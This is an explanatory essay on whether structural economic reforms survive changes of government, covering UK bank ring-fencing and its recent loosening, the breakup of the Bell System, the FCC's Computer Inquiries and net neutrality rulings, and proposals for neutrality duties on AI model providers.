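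A parliamentary commission expected banks to test the ring-fence over time and wanted to "electrify" it. The 2013 Act therefore lets the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, break up a group that undermines its ring-fence, if the Treasury consents. The PRA has never used this power.

Britain's ring-fencing rules took full effect on 1 January 2019, more than seven years after the Vickers report. The Conservatives were in office throughout, so no hostile government had the chance to cancel the rules before they were fully in place.

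Only groups with more than £25 billion of retail deposits had to comply. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) lists five: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander. Other banks could avoid the requirement by staying below the threshold. In 2020 Goldman Sachs stopped opening accounts at Marcus, its British savings business, as deposits there approached the limit.

The Bank of England working paper *Separating retail and investment banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2020) compared banks' behaviour before and after ring-fencing, according to how much it affected their funding. Deposits that could no longer support investment banking went into mortgages, which became cheaper for households without a fall in lending standards. The affected banking groups also offered companies fewer standby credit lines and underwrote fewer of their securities. The mortgage market became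 more concentrated, and smaller banks took more risk in response to the increased competition.

The Treasury cites the paper's estimate that, from 2010 to 2019, retail deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than money from financial markets. On a £10 million loan, that is £70,000 a year. The fence was partly meant to keep this advantage from investment banks. The Treasury now uses the same figure to argue for loosening the fence, because a growing company that needs a product available only outside it may have to pay more to borrow.

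### Labour's changes

The law required an independent review soon after ring-fencing was fully in place. A panel led by the former fund manager Keith Skeoch published it as the Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading Independent Review (2022). According to the Treasury's summary, the panel found that ring-fencing had made the big retail banks more resilient and recommended keeping it, but thought the rules too rigid because most of them were in legislation. The Conservative government drew up changes in 2023 but lost the 2024 election before it could make them. Labour then adopted the package, which A&O Shearman's *HM Treasury Statement on Reforms to Bank Ring-Fencing* describes.

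The changes took effect in February 2025 through an order, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament can approve or reject but not normally amend. The order raised the deposit threshold from £25 billion to £35 billion and exempted retail-focused groups whose trading assets were below 10% of their core capital. The higher threshold mostly offset inflation. Prices had risen by more than a third since 2013, so £25 billion then was worth about £34 billion in early 2025. Without the increase, inflation would have gradually brought smaller banks under the rule.

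In May 2026, the Treasury announced a second round that goes further. A ring-fenced bank could do otherwise prohibited business, as long as it made up no more than 10% of the bank's total risk-weighted assets for credit (its loans, weighted by risk). A bank with £180 billion of ordinary risk-weighted loans could add £20 billion, which is 10% of the resulting £200 billion. The Treasury thinks this "New Growth Allowance" could support up to £80 billion of financing. As with the Fed's old cap on securities revenue, a bank could raise its limit by expanding its permitted business.

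Other changes would alter the ring-fence by changing definitions. The law now lists the derivatives a ring-fenced bank may sell to customers. In a July consultation, HM Treasury proposed allowing any derivative that does not incur an extra capital charge for exotic products, while keeping some safeguards, such as a ban on derivatives tied to cryptoassets. If the PRA later changed which products incur the charge, it would also change which derivatives ring-fenced banks may sell, even if it made the change for unrelated reasons. In the same consultation, HM Treasury proposed taking some retail investment funds off the list of financial firms that a ring-fenced bank may not lend to.

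The most lasting change may be to the ring-fence's legal form. A bill now before Parliament would move detailed parts of the fence from legislation into the PRA's own rules, and would excuse the PRA from making ring-fencing rules where it thinks other regulations already achieve the purpose. HM Treasury's *Banking reforms to boost investment by billions for British businesses* presents this as a move away from "rigid legislation". The basic structure would stay in statute, but the PRA could loosen or tighten much of the rest without asking Parliament, and could waive requirements for individual banks. The PRA is independent of ministers, which offers some protection when governments change, though the Fed, also an independent regulator, weakened the Glass-Steagall Act.

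The Treasury did refuse one request from some banks, which was to let the protected bank lend to the rest of its group without holding capital against the risk. It refused because the change would make each side depend more on the other's money, which the fence exists to prevent. Some of the banks had also worried that the change would damage depositors' confidence.

### Which party wants the fence

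Labour was in opposition when Vickers reported, and Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate* records a Labour peer recalling that his side generally approved. Fifteen years later, the Conservatives want to remove the ring-fence their own coalition government introduced. Hansard's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows that in July 2026 their spokesman in the House of Lords moved to repeal it entirely. He argued that stronger capital rules and better plans for failing banks had made it redundant, and attributed to the Skeoch panel an estimate that it costs banks £1.5 billion a year. Another peer replied that the same panel had wanted to keep it.

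It would therefore have been hard to predict what happened to the ring-fence from the party in power alone. A Conservative-led government created it, a Conservative government planned the first loosening, and Labour carried that out and then proposed a larger one while opposing abolition. The bill also continued after John Healey replaced Rachel Reeves as chancellor in July 2026. It had reached the Commons by late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

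The Conservative pledge threatens ring-fencing more directly than anything has threatened the Volcker Rule. An American party that wanted to repeal section 619 would usually need sixty votes in the Senate. A British government with a solid majority in the Commons can usually repeal a statute within a year or so, and the Lords can delay the repeal but rarely stop it. The next general election must take place by August 2029.

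## The breakup of the Bell System

The lawsuit that broke up the American telephone monopoly was even less protected from a change of government than Britain's ring-fence, since any of three presidents could have ordered the Justice Department to drop it. The case lasted from 1974 until AT&T settled in 1982, and the settlement's restrictions remained in force until Congress replaced them in 1996.

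The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) headed a group known as the Bell System. Its local operating companies ran the wires to homes and offices, Long Lines carried calls between cities, Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, put its workforce in 1974 at one million people. It had more than 85% of local telephone service, about 85% of long-distance service and 82% of the market for telephone equipment.

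### The decree of 1956

The Justice Department first sued to break up the Bell System in January 1949, under President Harry Truman. The local companies bought almost all their equipment from Western Electric, so the department wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric and split it into three competing firms.

After Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953, AT&T lobbied for dismissal of the government's antitrust suit. The Defense Department supported the company because Bell Laboratories did a great deal of military research. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how Eisenhower's attorney general asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". AT&T offered to license its patents, and in January 1956 the Justice Department accepted a consent decree on roughly those terms.

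The decree let AT&T keep Western Electric but confined the company to regulated telephone service and government work. This line-of-business restriction kept AT&T out of the computer industry. AT&T also had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and later ones for a reasonable fee. Three years later a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit", because Western Electric was still the Bell System's exclusive supplier.

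To test how the free patents affected other inventors, Watzinger and colleagues compared 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with about 70,000 patents from the same years and technical fields that other inventors had cited equally often until then. A patent that cites an earlier one usually builds on it. In the first five years after the patents became free, other companies' citations of the Bell patents rose by 17% relative to the comparison group, or about 1,000 extra citations. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those by large, old companies by only about 6%.

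None of the gain came in telecommunications, although about 42% of the patents were in that field. A start-up could now copy Bell's designs for a telephone switch, but the local Bell companies were the main customers for switches and they still bought from Western Electric. Citations are a rough measure of invention, because patent examiners add some of them, but the pattern suggests that a duty to license did little while the same firm owned both the equipment maker and its main customers. The licences helped in industries where AT&T did not compete, and the other half of the decree barred AT&T from entering those industries.

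### Filing the second suit

By the early 1970s other companies wanted to sell telephones and long-distance calls. One of them, MCI, sent calls between cities by microwave, but it needed Bell's local wires to reach its customers, and AT&T refused to connect it. AT&T also banned customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines. The FCC struck down the ban in 1968, but AT&T kept finding new ways to resist.

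Thomas Kauper, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division from 1972 to 1976, recounts what followed in *The AT&T Case* (2009), largely from memory. He recalls FCC officials telling him that AT&T was "unregulatable" and that the only people who fully understood the company worked for it.

Kauper had promised AT&T's lawyers a hearing with Attorney General William Saxbe before any decision. When they met on 20 November 1974, one of the lawyers asked Saxbe what he was thinking, and he said he intended to sue. The department filed the case that afternoon, while President Gerald Ford was travelling in Japan. The complaint asked the court to separate Western Electric, Long Lines and the local companies from one another.

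Four successive heads of the Antitrust Division kept the case going. On the eve of the trial in early 1981, Jimmy Carter's antitrust chief, Sanford Litvack, had nearly agreed to settle for a much smaller breakup. AT&T would have given up Pacific Telephone, two smaller local companies and 40% of Western Electric, and accepted detailed rules on connecting its long-distance rivals. Ronald Reagan then took office, and his appointee, William Baxter, rejected the deal.

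### Pressure to drop the case

Reagan had criticised the suit during his campaign. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and his commerce secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, publicly called for its dismissal, and a cabinet task force recommended that the president order the dismissal. Baxter, a Stanford law professor, said in April 1981 that he would "litigate it to the eyeballs", according to Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases with A T & T*.

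An assistant attorney general cannot normally defy the cabinet, but Baxter answered only to the White House because both of his superiors had recused themselves over conflicts of interest. Kauper thinks Attorney General William French Smith would probably have dismissed the case if he had been free to. James Baker, the White House chief of staff, worried about how it would look if the president ordered a dismissal less than a decade after a scandal over the settlement of another antitrust case.

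On 11 September 1981, Judge Harold Greene refused AT&T's request to end the trial early. He wrote that the government's evidence showed that the Bell System had violated the antitrust laws. Kauper suspects that Greene, who knew about the pressure on Baxter, worded the ruling partly to strengthen Baxter's position. The ruling made dismissing the case more embarrassing.

The Defense Department made much the same argument in 1981 as it had in the 1950s, and a new Republican administration was again willing to listen. The outcome differed because the official in charge refused to give way and a judge had already heard the government's evidence. If Smith had not had a conflict of interest, the breakup might never have happened, so the case is a poor model for reforms that have to survive an election.

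### Baxter's reasoning

Baxter's theory was narrower than the 1974 complaint. In testimony printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Proposed Antitrust Settlement of U.S. v. A.T. & T* (1982), he attributed the problem to one company owning both a regulated natural monopoly and other businesses. A natural monopoly is a service that one firm can provide more cheaply than several, as with local telephone wires at the time.

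Regulation makes the combination worse. Suppose a state lets a local telephone company charge customers enough to cover its costs and earn a fixed profit. The company needs switches that an independent maker would sell for $100 million, but it pays its sister company $120 million for them. The regulator lets it recover the full price from customers, and the sister company, whose profits nobody regulates, keeps the extra $20 million, which it could use to undercut its competitors. A regulator can stop this only by working out what the switches should have cost.

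The owner can also favour its own long-distance service by giving rivals slow or poor connections to the local wires. The FCC had issued orders against such conduct for years. Baxter wanted to remove the motive, since a local company with no long-distance affiliate would gain nothing by discriminating against MCI.

In the same testimony he explained why he distrusted court orders about conduct. An order has to be general enough that the company cannot easily evade it, but specific enough to add something to the law. It also needs constant monitoring and may stop the company from competing legitimately. He still put conduct rules into the AT&T settlement because he expected the local companies to favour their former affiliates for a while out of loyalty and habit. The decree required the local companies to treat all suppliers and long-distance carriers equally.

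Greene never decided whether AT&T had illegally subsidised its competitive businesses. He postponed that legal question when he refused to end the trial early, and the case settled before he ruled on it.

### The IBM suit

Baxter's division was also handling a huge case against IBM, the dominant computer maker. The Justice Department had sued IBM on 17 January 1969, three days before Lyndon Johnson left office. The AT&T case was filed more than five years later, but by early January 1982 its trial was nearly over, while IBM's was still dragging on. Kauper quotes a government lawyer who called the IBM trial "not a trial but an institution", and he blames the delay largely on the judge.

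Baxter dropped the IBM suit on 8 January 1982, the day he settled with AT&T. He gave Congress three reasons:

- The government had accused IBM of monopolising large general-purpose business computers, but by 1982 small machines could do much of the same work.
- The best evidence of unfair pricing concerned a scientific computer, which lay outside that market. Its main competitor, Control Data, had sold far more machines of that kind.
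- Nobody had proposed a useful remedy. Western Electric and the local telephone companies were already distinct businesses, but Baxter saw no obvious way to divide IBM.

Four makers of equipment that plugged into IBM's computers had also sued over some of the same conduct and lost. In *AT&T and IBM*, Goodale accepts that Baxter could reasonably have thought the government's case counterproductive. But he warns that dropping a predecessor's suit suggests that the best defence is "delay and political good fortune".

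The strength of the evidence and the speed of the judge better explain why the two cases ended differently. The kind of remedy and the change of president don't explain it, because both cases sought a structural remedy through the courts and the same official ended both on the same day. A slow trial gave IBM's market thirteen years to change, which made the facts the government set out to prove in 1969 less relevant. AI markets change faster than computers did in the 1970s, so a lawsuit to break up an AI company would face this problem much sooner.

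### Seven regional companies

AT&T had several reasons to settle. After Greene's ruling, it expected to lose. It also feared that Congress would pass something worse, according to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*. Finally, the settlement would free it from the 1956 decree and allow it to sell computers.

Greene approved the agreement in August 1982 after requiring ten changes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) gave AT&T eighteen months to transfer its local companies to its shareholders. AT&T kept Long Lines, Western Electric and most of Bell Laboratories, and gave up 22 local companies, which held about two thirds of its assets. On 1 January 1984 the 22 began operating as seven regional companies, which newspapers called the Baby Bells.

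Baxter told Congress that leaving the rest of AT&T together would also meet the Defense Department's concerns. The 1974 complaint had also sought to separate Western Electric, so keeping it within AT&T gave the military part of what it had wanted.

The decree imposed several lasting limits:

- The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier connections equal in type, quality and price to AT&T's.
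- They could not provide long-distance or information services, or make telephone equipment.
- They could not enter most other unregulated businesses.
- AT&T could never buy back a local company.

Greene's changes let the regional companies sell telephones made by others and keep the profitable Yellow Pages. A company could have a restriction lifted if it showed "no substantial possibility" of using its monopoly to impede competition in the new market. The decree set no end date for the restrictions, and the court kept the power to change them.

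### Greene as regulator

The regional companies began asking for exceptions almost at once. Each request went to Greene, who had to predict how a telephone company would behave in a market it had not entered. Kauper, who had wanted a breakup partly to avoid this kind of supervision, calls the judge's role inappropriate and ineffective, though he concedes that Greene may have had little choice. Kauper also doubts that it was wise to shut the local companies out of long distance.

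The Justice Department had pledged to report to the court every three years on whether the restrictions were still necessary, according to a 1993 appeals ruling by Judge Stephen Williams. Its first report, in 1987, recommended removing most of them, even though the department had negotiated them earlier in the Reagan administration. Judge Greene still kept the bans on long distance and equipment making.

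An appeals court told Judge Harold Greene to reconsider the third ban, which covered information services, and in 1991 he lifted it with obvious reluctance. The appeals court upheld that decision in 1993.

Meanwhile the companies had turned to Congress. The breakup had created seven rich companies with a shared interest in loosening its restrictions, and they had customers and employees in nearly every state. Taylor, in *Fight For The Future*, describes a contest involving "hundreds of lawyers, consultants, and assorted propagandists". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* (1992), a bill that did not become law, would have let the companies apply to the attorney general to enter the forbidden markets.

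In the mid-1990s the Justice Department tried a smaller step, asking Greene to allow a supervised trial in which one regional company, Ameritech, would sell long-distance service in a limited area once it faced real local competition. The department's *Motion of the United States for a Modification of the Decree* sets out the plan, but Congress acted before the trial could begin.

### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

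Bill Clinton signed the act in February 1996, after a Republican Congress had passed it by 91 votes to 5 in the Senate and 414 to 16 in the House. The act ended the decree and its ban on long distance service by the regional companies. A regional company could now enter long distance in its home states, one at a time, if it first opened its local network to competitors.

DINF's *Special Provisions Concerning Bell Operating Companies* (1997) reprints the test in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 for letting a Bell company sell long-distance service in its own region. The company normally needed a competitor with its own equipment already serving local customers. It also had to meet a fourteen-item checklist, which included leasing its lines to rivals, listing their customers in the telephone book and letting people keep their numbers when they switched. The FCC had 90 days to decide on each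 application and had to give substantial weight to the attorney general's opinion. The act forbade the FCC to shorten or lengthen the checklist, so a friendlier commission could not drop an item.

Even then, the company had to run long-distance service through a separate affiliate with its own books, directors and staff. This requirement, a form of functional separation, expired three years after approval because the FCC did not extend it.

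| Limit in the 1982 decree | Replacement | When the original ban or its replacement ended |
|---|---|---|
| No long-distance service | FCC approval for each state, then three years of functional separation | Bans ended between 1999 and 2003; separation ended by December 2006 |
| No equipment making | Permission once the FCC had approved the company's long-distance service in one state | Bans ended from December 1999 |
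| No information services | Four years of functional separation for some services | Greene lifted the ban in 1991; separation ended in 2000 |
| AT&T may not buy a local company | Ordinary merger review | Ban ended in 1996 |

Congress made the structural safeguard in this statute short-lived but set no expiry date for some conduct rules against discrimination. A regional company still had to connect rivals as quickly as it connected its own long-distance business, and charge itself at least as much as it charged them.

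The FCC's record of applications under the entry test lists five refusals in 1997 and 1998 and the first approval, for New York, in December 1999. The FCC approved the last states in December 2003. The refusals stopped after October 1998, more than two years before George W. Bush succeeded Clinton, so the change of president doesn't explain why they stopped. Companies with weak applications learned to withdraw them and try again. Kauper concludes that the act's attempt to open local markets was not an overwhelming success.

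### The companies recombine

The regional companies started merging soon after the act passed. Southwestern Bell, by then called SBC, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. Bell Atlantic bought NYNEX in 1997 and became Verizon after another merger in 2000. A newer company, Qwest, bought US West.

In 2005 SBC bought AT&T and took its name. The decree's ban on reunion had applied only to purchases by AT&T, but its ban on the local companies offering long-distance service had kept them from buying AT&T. Congress had since replaced both bans. In 2006 Verizon bought MCI, whose complaints had helped start the case. At the end of that year AT&T bought BellSouth. It then owned four of the seven regional companies and the old long-distance network.

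When AT&T agreed to the breakup, an Arthur D. Little executive said that it seemed to have given away the store but had really "gained the store". He thought AT&T was better off without its local companies, but one of them bought it twenty-three years later.

Regulators approved these mergers under presidents of both parties. Once Congress had removed the decree, later administrations could not revive it and could only oppose each deal under ordinary merger law. The mergers only partly rebuilt the Bell System. AT&T had spun off its equipment business and most of Bell Laboratories as Lucent in 1996, and by 2006 mobile and cable companies also offered telephone service. Kauper calls the claim that AT&T simply recreated itself "specious", because the markets of 2009 were far more competitive than those of 1974.

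### Whether the breakup was needed

Critics in 1982 thought the government was damaging the best telephone system in the world. They also feared higher local bills, because profits from long-distance calls had helped pay for local service. Representative Ronald Mottl complained that AT&T was keeping every lucrative business and leaving the local companies with the unprofitable ones. Baxter replied that regulators could still subsidise local service by charging long-distance companies for access to local wires.

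Inflation-adjusted long-distance prices fell in the decade after the breakup. From 1985, however, the FCC moved part of the cost of local lines onto a fixed monthly charge on household bills. People who made few long-distance calls therefore had the least to gain.

Many people also expected Bell Laboratories to decline. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents in 232 technical groups where Bell had been active with patents in similar groups where it had not. Patenting in the two sets followed similar trends before 1982. From 1982 to 1990, Bell's groups produced 19% (about 1,065) more patents a year than the comparison predicted, with a plausible range of 7% to 31%. Companies outside the old Bell System accounted for the increase, and about half of it came from firms that already had patents in the same field.

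One study estimated how the breakup affected Bell's patenting by comparing it with a weighted combination of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, chosen to match Bell's patent counts before the breakup. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this comparison group, a difference of 24%. In a similar comparison, they filed about 16 more highly cited patents a year. The first figure may exaggerate the loss because IBM made up nearly half of the comparison group. The government dropped its antitrust suit against IBM on the day AT&T settled, and IBM may have become bolder as a result.

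The general rise may have other causes. Congress created a specialised patent court in 1982, and software patents became easier to get at about the same time. Watzinger and Schnitzer found an increase of 16% even without software and data patents, and research spending by telecommunications companies also rose. But the settlement combined the split with equal-access rules and AT&T's release from the 1956 limits, so their estimate can't isolate the effect of the separation.

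Equipment purchases provide more direct evidence. Watzinger and Schnitzer cite an earlier finding that Western Electric's share of the local companies' purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The 1956 decree had given rival manufacturers Bell's designs, but they gained little in telecommunications. After 1984, the local companies were also free to buy from them.

Kauper thinks new technology would probably have opened the market eventually without the breakup, but that it would have taken far longer under the FCC's old powers. He does not know whether Litvack's milder package of partial sales and connection rules would have been enough.

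## Net neutrality and the FCC's earlier Computer Inquiries

Since before the breakup, the FCC had been working on the problem Baxter described, using regulation instead of a lawsuit. It wanted telephone companies to sell computer services without abusing their control of the wires. It first required them to use a separate subsidiary, and later replaced that requirement with conduct rules. From 2010 it tried to impose another conduct rule, net neutrality, on companies that sell internet access.

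### AT&T's separate subsidiary

By the 1960s, companies such as IBM were selling data processing over telephone lines. A shop could send its payroll figures to a distant computer and get the results back the same way. Telephone companies wanted to sell these services too. According to the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *People of the State of California v. Federal Communications Commission* (1990), the FCC feared that telephone companies would give rivals worse connections and add the cost of their computer services to ordinary telephone bills. Baxter later described the same two abuses.

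The FCC held a series of proceedings called the Computer Inquiries. The first required telephone companies with annual revenue above $1 million to sell data processing only through a separate subsidiary. It exempted AT&T, which a 1956 consent decree already seemed to bar from that business. In Computer II (1980), the FCC applied the requirement to AT&T and lifted it for all other carriers.

Computer II also distinguished "basic" service, which carries a message, from "enhanced" service, which also processes information. The FCC would regulate only basic service. AT&T could sell enhanced service through a subsidiary with its own officers, accounts, technicians and sales staff. According to the FCC's *Computer III Remand Proceedings* (1990), the subsidiary could not own transmission lines, so it had to buy capacity at published rates, and neither AT&T nor the subsidiary could write software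 for the other. The FCC called this structural separation, but it was functional separation, like Britain's ring-fence, because AT&T still owned both businesses.

In late 1983, with seven regional companies about to take over the local wires, the FCC extended the separate-subsidiary requirement to them. It rejected accounting rules as a substitute because, if one employee sold a customer a telephone line and a data service in the same conversation, nobody could reliably say how much of that employee's pay belonged to each. A subsidiary that ordered its lines the way its rivals did would also make it easier to notice when rivals got worse lines.

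### Why the FCC changed its mind

The FCC confirmed that decision in June 1984. Fourteen months later it proposed dropping the subsidiary requirement, and it did so in Computer III in June 1986. The rule had lasted about six years for AT&T and less than three for the regional companies. Ronald Reagan was president both when the FCC extended the rule and when it dropped it, so a change of government doesn't explain the reversal.

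The FCC had decided that separation cost too much. Companies had to duplicate staff and buildings, and they could not easily sell telephone and data services as one package. The FCC's main example was a voicemail system that AT&T had developed in the early 1980s. The FCC had refused to let AT&T sell it through its local companies, and by 1986 the agency thought the public still had nothing equivalent. It also thought that bad connections had become harder to hide, because large competitors such as IBM could monitor their own connections. These competitors could also bypass the local company with microwave links.

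Computer III put four duties in the subsidiary's place. A regional company had to:

- give competitors connections equal to those its own services used, and open more of its network to them over time;
- warn them about changes to the network;
- share information about how customers used the network;
- follow accounting rules that kept the costs of regulated and unregulated services apart.

California and several other parties sued. In 1990 the Ninth Circuit agreed that separation had costs, although it called the evidence marginal, and it accepted that the equal-access rules might prevent discrimination. It objected to the accounting rules because the FCC had found in 1983 that accounting could not stop companies from moving costs onto telephone bills, and the agency could not show that anything relevant had changed since. Equal access didn't solve this problem, because a telephone company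 could give rivals a perfect connection and still wrongly record some of its sales staff's wages as telephone costs.

After the court cancelled the repeal, FCC staff gave the regional companies a temporary waiver that let them keep selling their existing services without a separate subsidiary. The FCC then strengthened the accounting rules with outside audits. It also adopted price caps, which tied telephone rates to inflation and other outside factors instead of each company's costs, so a company gained little by exaggerating its costs.

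In *The People of the State of California v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), the Ninth Circuit accepted these changes but found that the FCC had scaled back its plan for opening the networks without explaining why separation was still unnecessary. The court sent the case back again, and the FCC again let the companies continue without separation. The FCC was still asking for public comments in its *Computer III Further Remand Proceedings* (1998). An agency must justify a repeal in court, and the FCC twice failed to do so, but the companies stayed free of the separation rules because the FCC also decided who received a waiver.

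The accounting rules had some effect. In its 1989 and 1990 rate reviews, FCC staff disallowed about $214 million in charges because the costs belonged to an unregulated business, the wiring inside customers' buildings. The FCC cited this figure to defend its own policy. The figure suggests that auditors could catch companies shifting costs into regulated rates, but also that companies were still doing it.

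### Which kind of service broadband is

Net neutrality means that a company selling internet access should not block, slow or favour particular lawful websites and services. A cable company that also sells television has a motive to slow Netflix.

The FCC's power to require neutrality depends on a distinction between basic and enhanced service that began in Computer II, as Linebaugh (2022) explains in *Net Neutrality Law*. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress turned these categories into "telecommunications service" and "information service", respectively. A company that sells telecommunications service is a common carrier and must offer everyone reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. The FCC has little power over information services. Broadband carries whatever data the customer chooses, as a telephone line does, but it also lets customers find and store information.

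In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service. The Supreme Court upheld that choice in *Brand X* (2005) under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Court added that the FCC could later adopt another reasonable reading if it justified the change.

### Four votes of three to two

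The FCC first set out its neutrality principles in a 2005 policy statement. In 2008 it ordered Comcast to stop blocking file-sharing software, but in 2010 an appeals court ruled 3–0 that the FCC had no authority to do this. The FCC's next four formal decisions on neutrality each passed 3–2, with the president's party in the majority. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Net Neutrality Debate* (2021) gives the votes on the first three, and Hamilton (2024) reports the fourth.

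| FCC decision | President | In force | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010: first binding rules | Obama | November 2011 to January 2014 | A court struck down most of them |
| February 2015: stricter rules | Obama | June 2015 to June 2018 | The FCC repealed them |
| December 2017: repeal | Trump | Since June 2018 | The FCC voted to reverse it in 2024, but a court blocked the change |
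| April 2024: 2015 rules restored | Biden | Never | A court suspended and then cancelled them |

The 2010 rules barred broadband companies from blocking lawful websites. They also barred fixed-line home providers, but not mobile ones, from unreasonable discrimination. The FCC still classified broadband as an information service, and in January 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that the agency could not impose common-carrier duties on such a service. The court struck down both bans but left in place the duty to disclose network practices.

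In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and banned providers from blocking or slowing particular services and from taking payment for priority. The D.C. Circuit upheld this in 2016 by two votes to one. After Trump took office, the FCC reversed the classification and repealed almost everything except the disclosure rule, arguing that lighter regulation would encourage investment. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the repeal in October 2019, having accepted opposite readings of the same statute within three and a half years.

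Congress never settled the question. In 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to overturn the repeal, but the House did not take up the resolution. The next year the House voted 232 to 190 to restore the 2015 rules, and the Senate did not take up that bill.

Joe Biden urged the FCC in July 2021 to consider new rules, but the commission lacked a Democratic majority until the Senate confirmed a fifth member in September 2023. The FCC (2024) said that the restored rules would not regulate prices. The order was due to take effect on 22 July 2024 but was delayed by two weeks (Sixth Circuit, *In re*, 2024), and the court suspended it on 1 August. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC's Net Neutrality Redux* (2024), the judges thought the FCC would probably lose because Congress had not clearly given it the power to decide such a major question. By then, binding neutrality rules had been in force for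 a little over five of the previous fourteen years.

### *Loper Bright* and the next FCC

In June 2024, two months after the FCC's vote, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, so judges must now decide the best meaning of a statute for themselves. The Sixth Circuit did so in *In re* (2025), decided on 2 January, and held that broadband is an information service. The court listed how each administration had undone the last one's policy, and wrote that applying *Loper Bright* "means we can end the FCC's vacillations."

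Under *Chevron*, a statute could have two reasonable readings, and a new FCC majority could switch from one to the other if it gave a good explanation. Courts now decide which single reading is correct, and the Sixth Circuit has done so. A future FCC could issue the same rules again, but it would have to persuade judges that the Sixth Circuit was wrong. It might succeed, since other appeals courts don't have to follow the Sixth Circuit and the Supreme Court could disagree with it. The surer route is for Congress to amend the act, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) suggests.

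*Loper Bright* can protect a rule as well as overturn one. If the Sixth Circuit had decided that broadband was a telecommunications service, Trump's appointees could not simply have changed the classification back. That ruling would not have guaranteed net neutrality, because the act lets the FCC excuse companies from common-carrier duties it finds unnecessary. The 2024 order excused broadband providers from most of those duties, and a hostile majority could have kept the classification and tried to excuse them from the rest.

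### California's law

California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, after the federal repeal. The FCC's repeal order had barred states from making such laws, but the D.C. Circuit struck down that part in 2019. The FCC cannot override state rules in an area it has no power to regulate, and it had given up the power it needed to overrule California when it classified broadband as an information service.

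In 2022 the Ninth Circuit also rejected the industry's claim that federal law preempted the California statute. The broadband companies' victory in the Sixth Circuit strengthened California's position because it confirmed that the FCC has little authority over broadband. Congress could still override the state law. The law has also survived because Democrats have controlled California's government ever since it passed.

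### What companies did without a federal rule

After its court victory in 2010, Comcast said it would keep following the FCC's principles. By then it had stopped blocking file-sharing and instead briefly slowed the heaviest users in a congested neighbourhood, whatever they were doing online. This suggests that a company may behave well without a binding rule, but Comcast had changed its system only after the FCC caught it. AT&T and Verizon had also followed neutrality principles for a time, because they had promised to do so to win approval for mergers.

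NCTA's *Net Neutrality*, a statement by the cable industry's trade association, argues that the FCC twice regulated without any proof of harm. Carr (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr*, argued that the internet had thrived without such regulation. (He became the FCC's chairman in 2025.)

The years since 2018 are a poor test of this claim, because broadband providers still had to disclose their practices, knew that a Democratic FCC might bring the rules back, and from 2021 had to obey California's law. In March 2021 AT&T stopped letting companies pay to exempt their services from customers' data limits. It blamed the California law for the change, which applied nationwide.

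It is also unclear whether the 2015 rules reduced investment. Opponents said they discouraged companies from building networks, and supporters denied it. The Congressional Research Service's 2021 report presents both claims without deciding between them. Comparing spending before and after would be hard to interpret, since the strictest rules lasted only three years and companies spent much of that time fighting them in court. A company planning a fibre network meant to last decades has little reason to change its plans for a rule it expects the next administration to repeal.

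### Neutrality for AI models

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it adopted the 2015 net neutrality rules, now wants similar duties for AI. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) argues that companies selling access to AI models should not be able to slow down or cut off customers that compete with them. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) provides the detailed proposal and draft legislation.

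Their main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that depended on Anthropic's Claude models and that OpenAI was negotiating to buy for about $3 billion in the spring of 2025. Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending access to some of its models, and some frustrated users switched to competing tools. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also selling its own coding tool, Claude Code. OpenAI's purchase later fell through. Windsurf now belongs to another company and offers Claude again.

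The case shows how suddenly a model company can cut off a customer. It doesn't show that Anthropic was protecting Claude Code, because a company might refuse to supply its main rival even if it had no coding tool of its own. Anthropic also said it was prioritizing lasting partnerships when allocating capacity.

Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) finds a broader problem in Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers to use its models to build a competing product. Read literally, the ban could cover any coding, legal or financial application that resembles one of Anthropic's. Brookings also points out that a customer can switch to OpenAI, Google or a cheap Chinese model, so one company's refusal to supply a customer may not do much damage unless all the leading companies refuse.

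The draft law would require a model company to:

- treat similarly situated customers alike in price, speed, reliability and access to model versions, unless a difference is reasonable;
- give no preference to applications it owns or has invested in, even when computing power is scarce;
- charge no fees for switching models or using several at once;
- sell access to a model without making customers buy unrelated products;
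- keep out of its own product plans any confidential business information it gets from customers' applications;
- publish its prices and its policies on service quality and refusals.

Companies could still sell faster service at a higher price. The draft and Besanson's proposed neutrality duties both cover speed as well as price.

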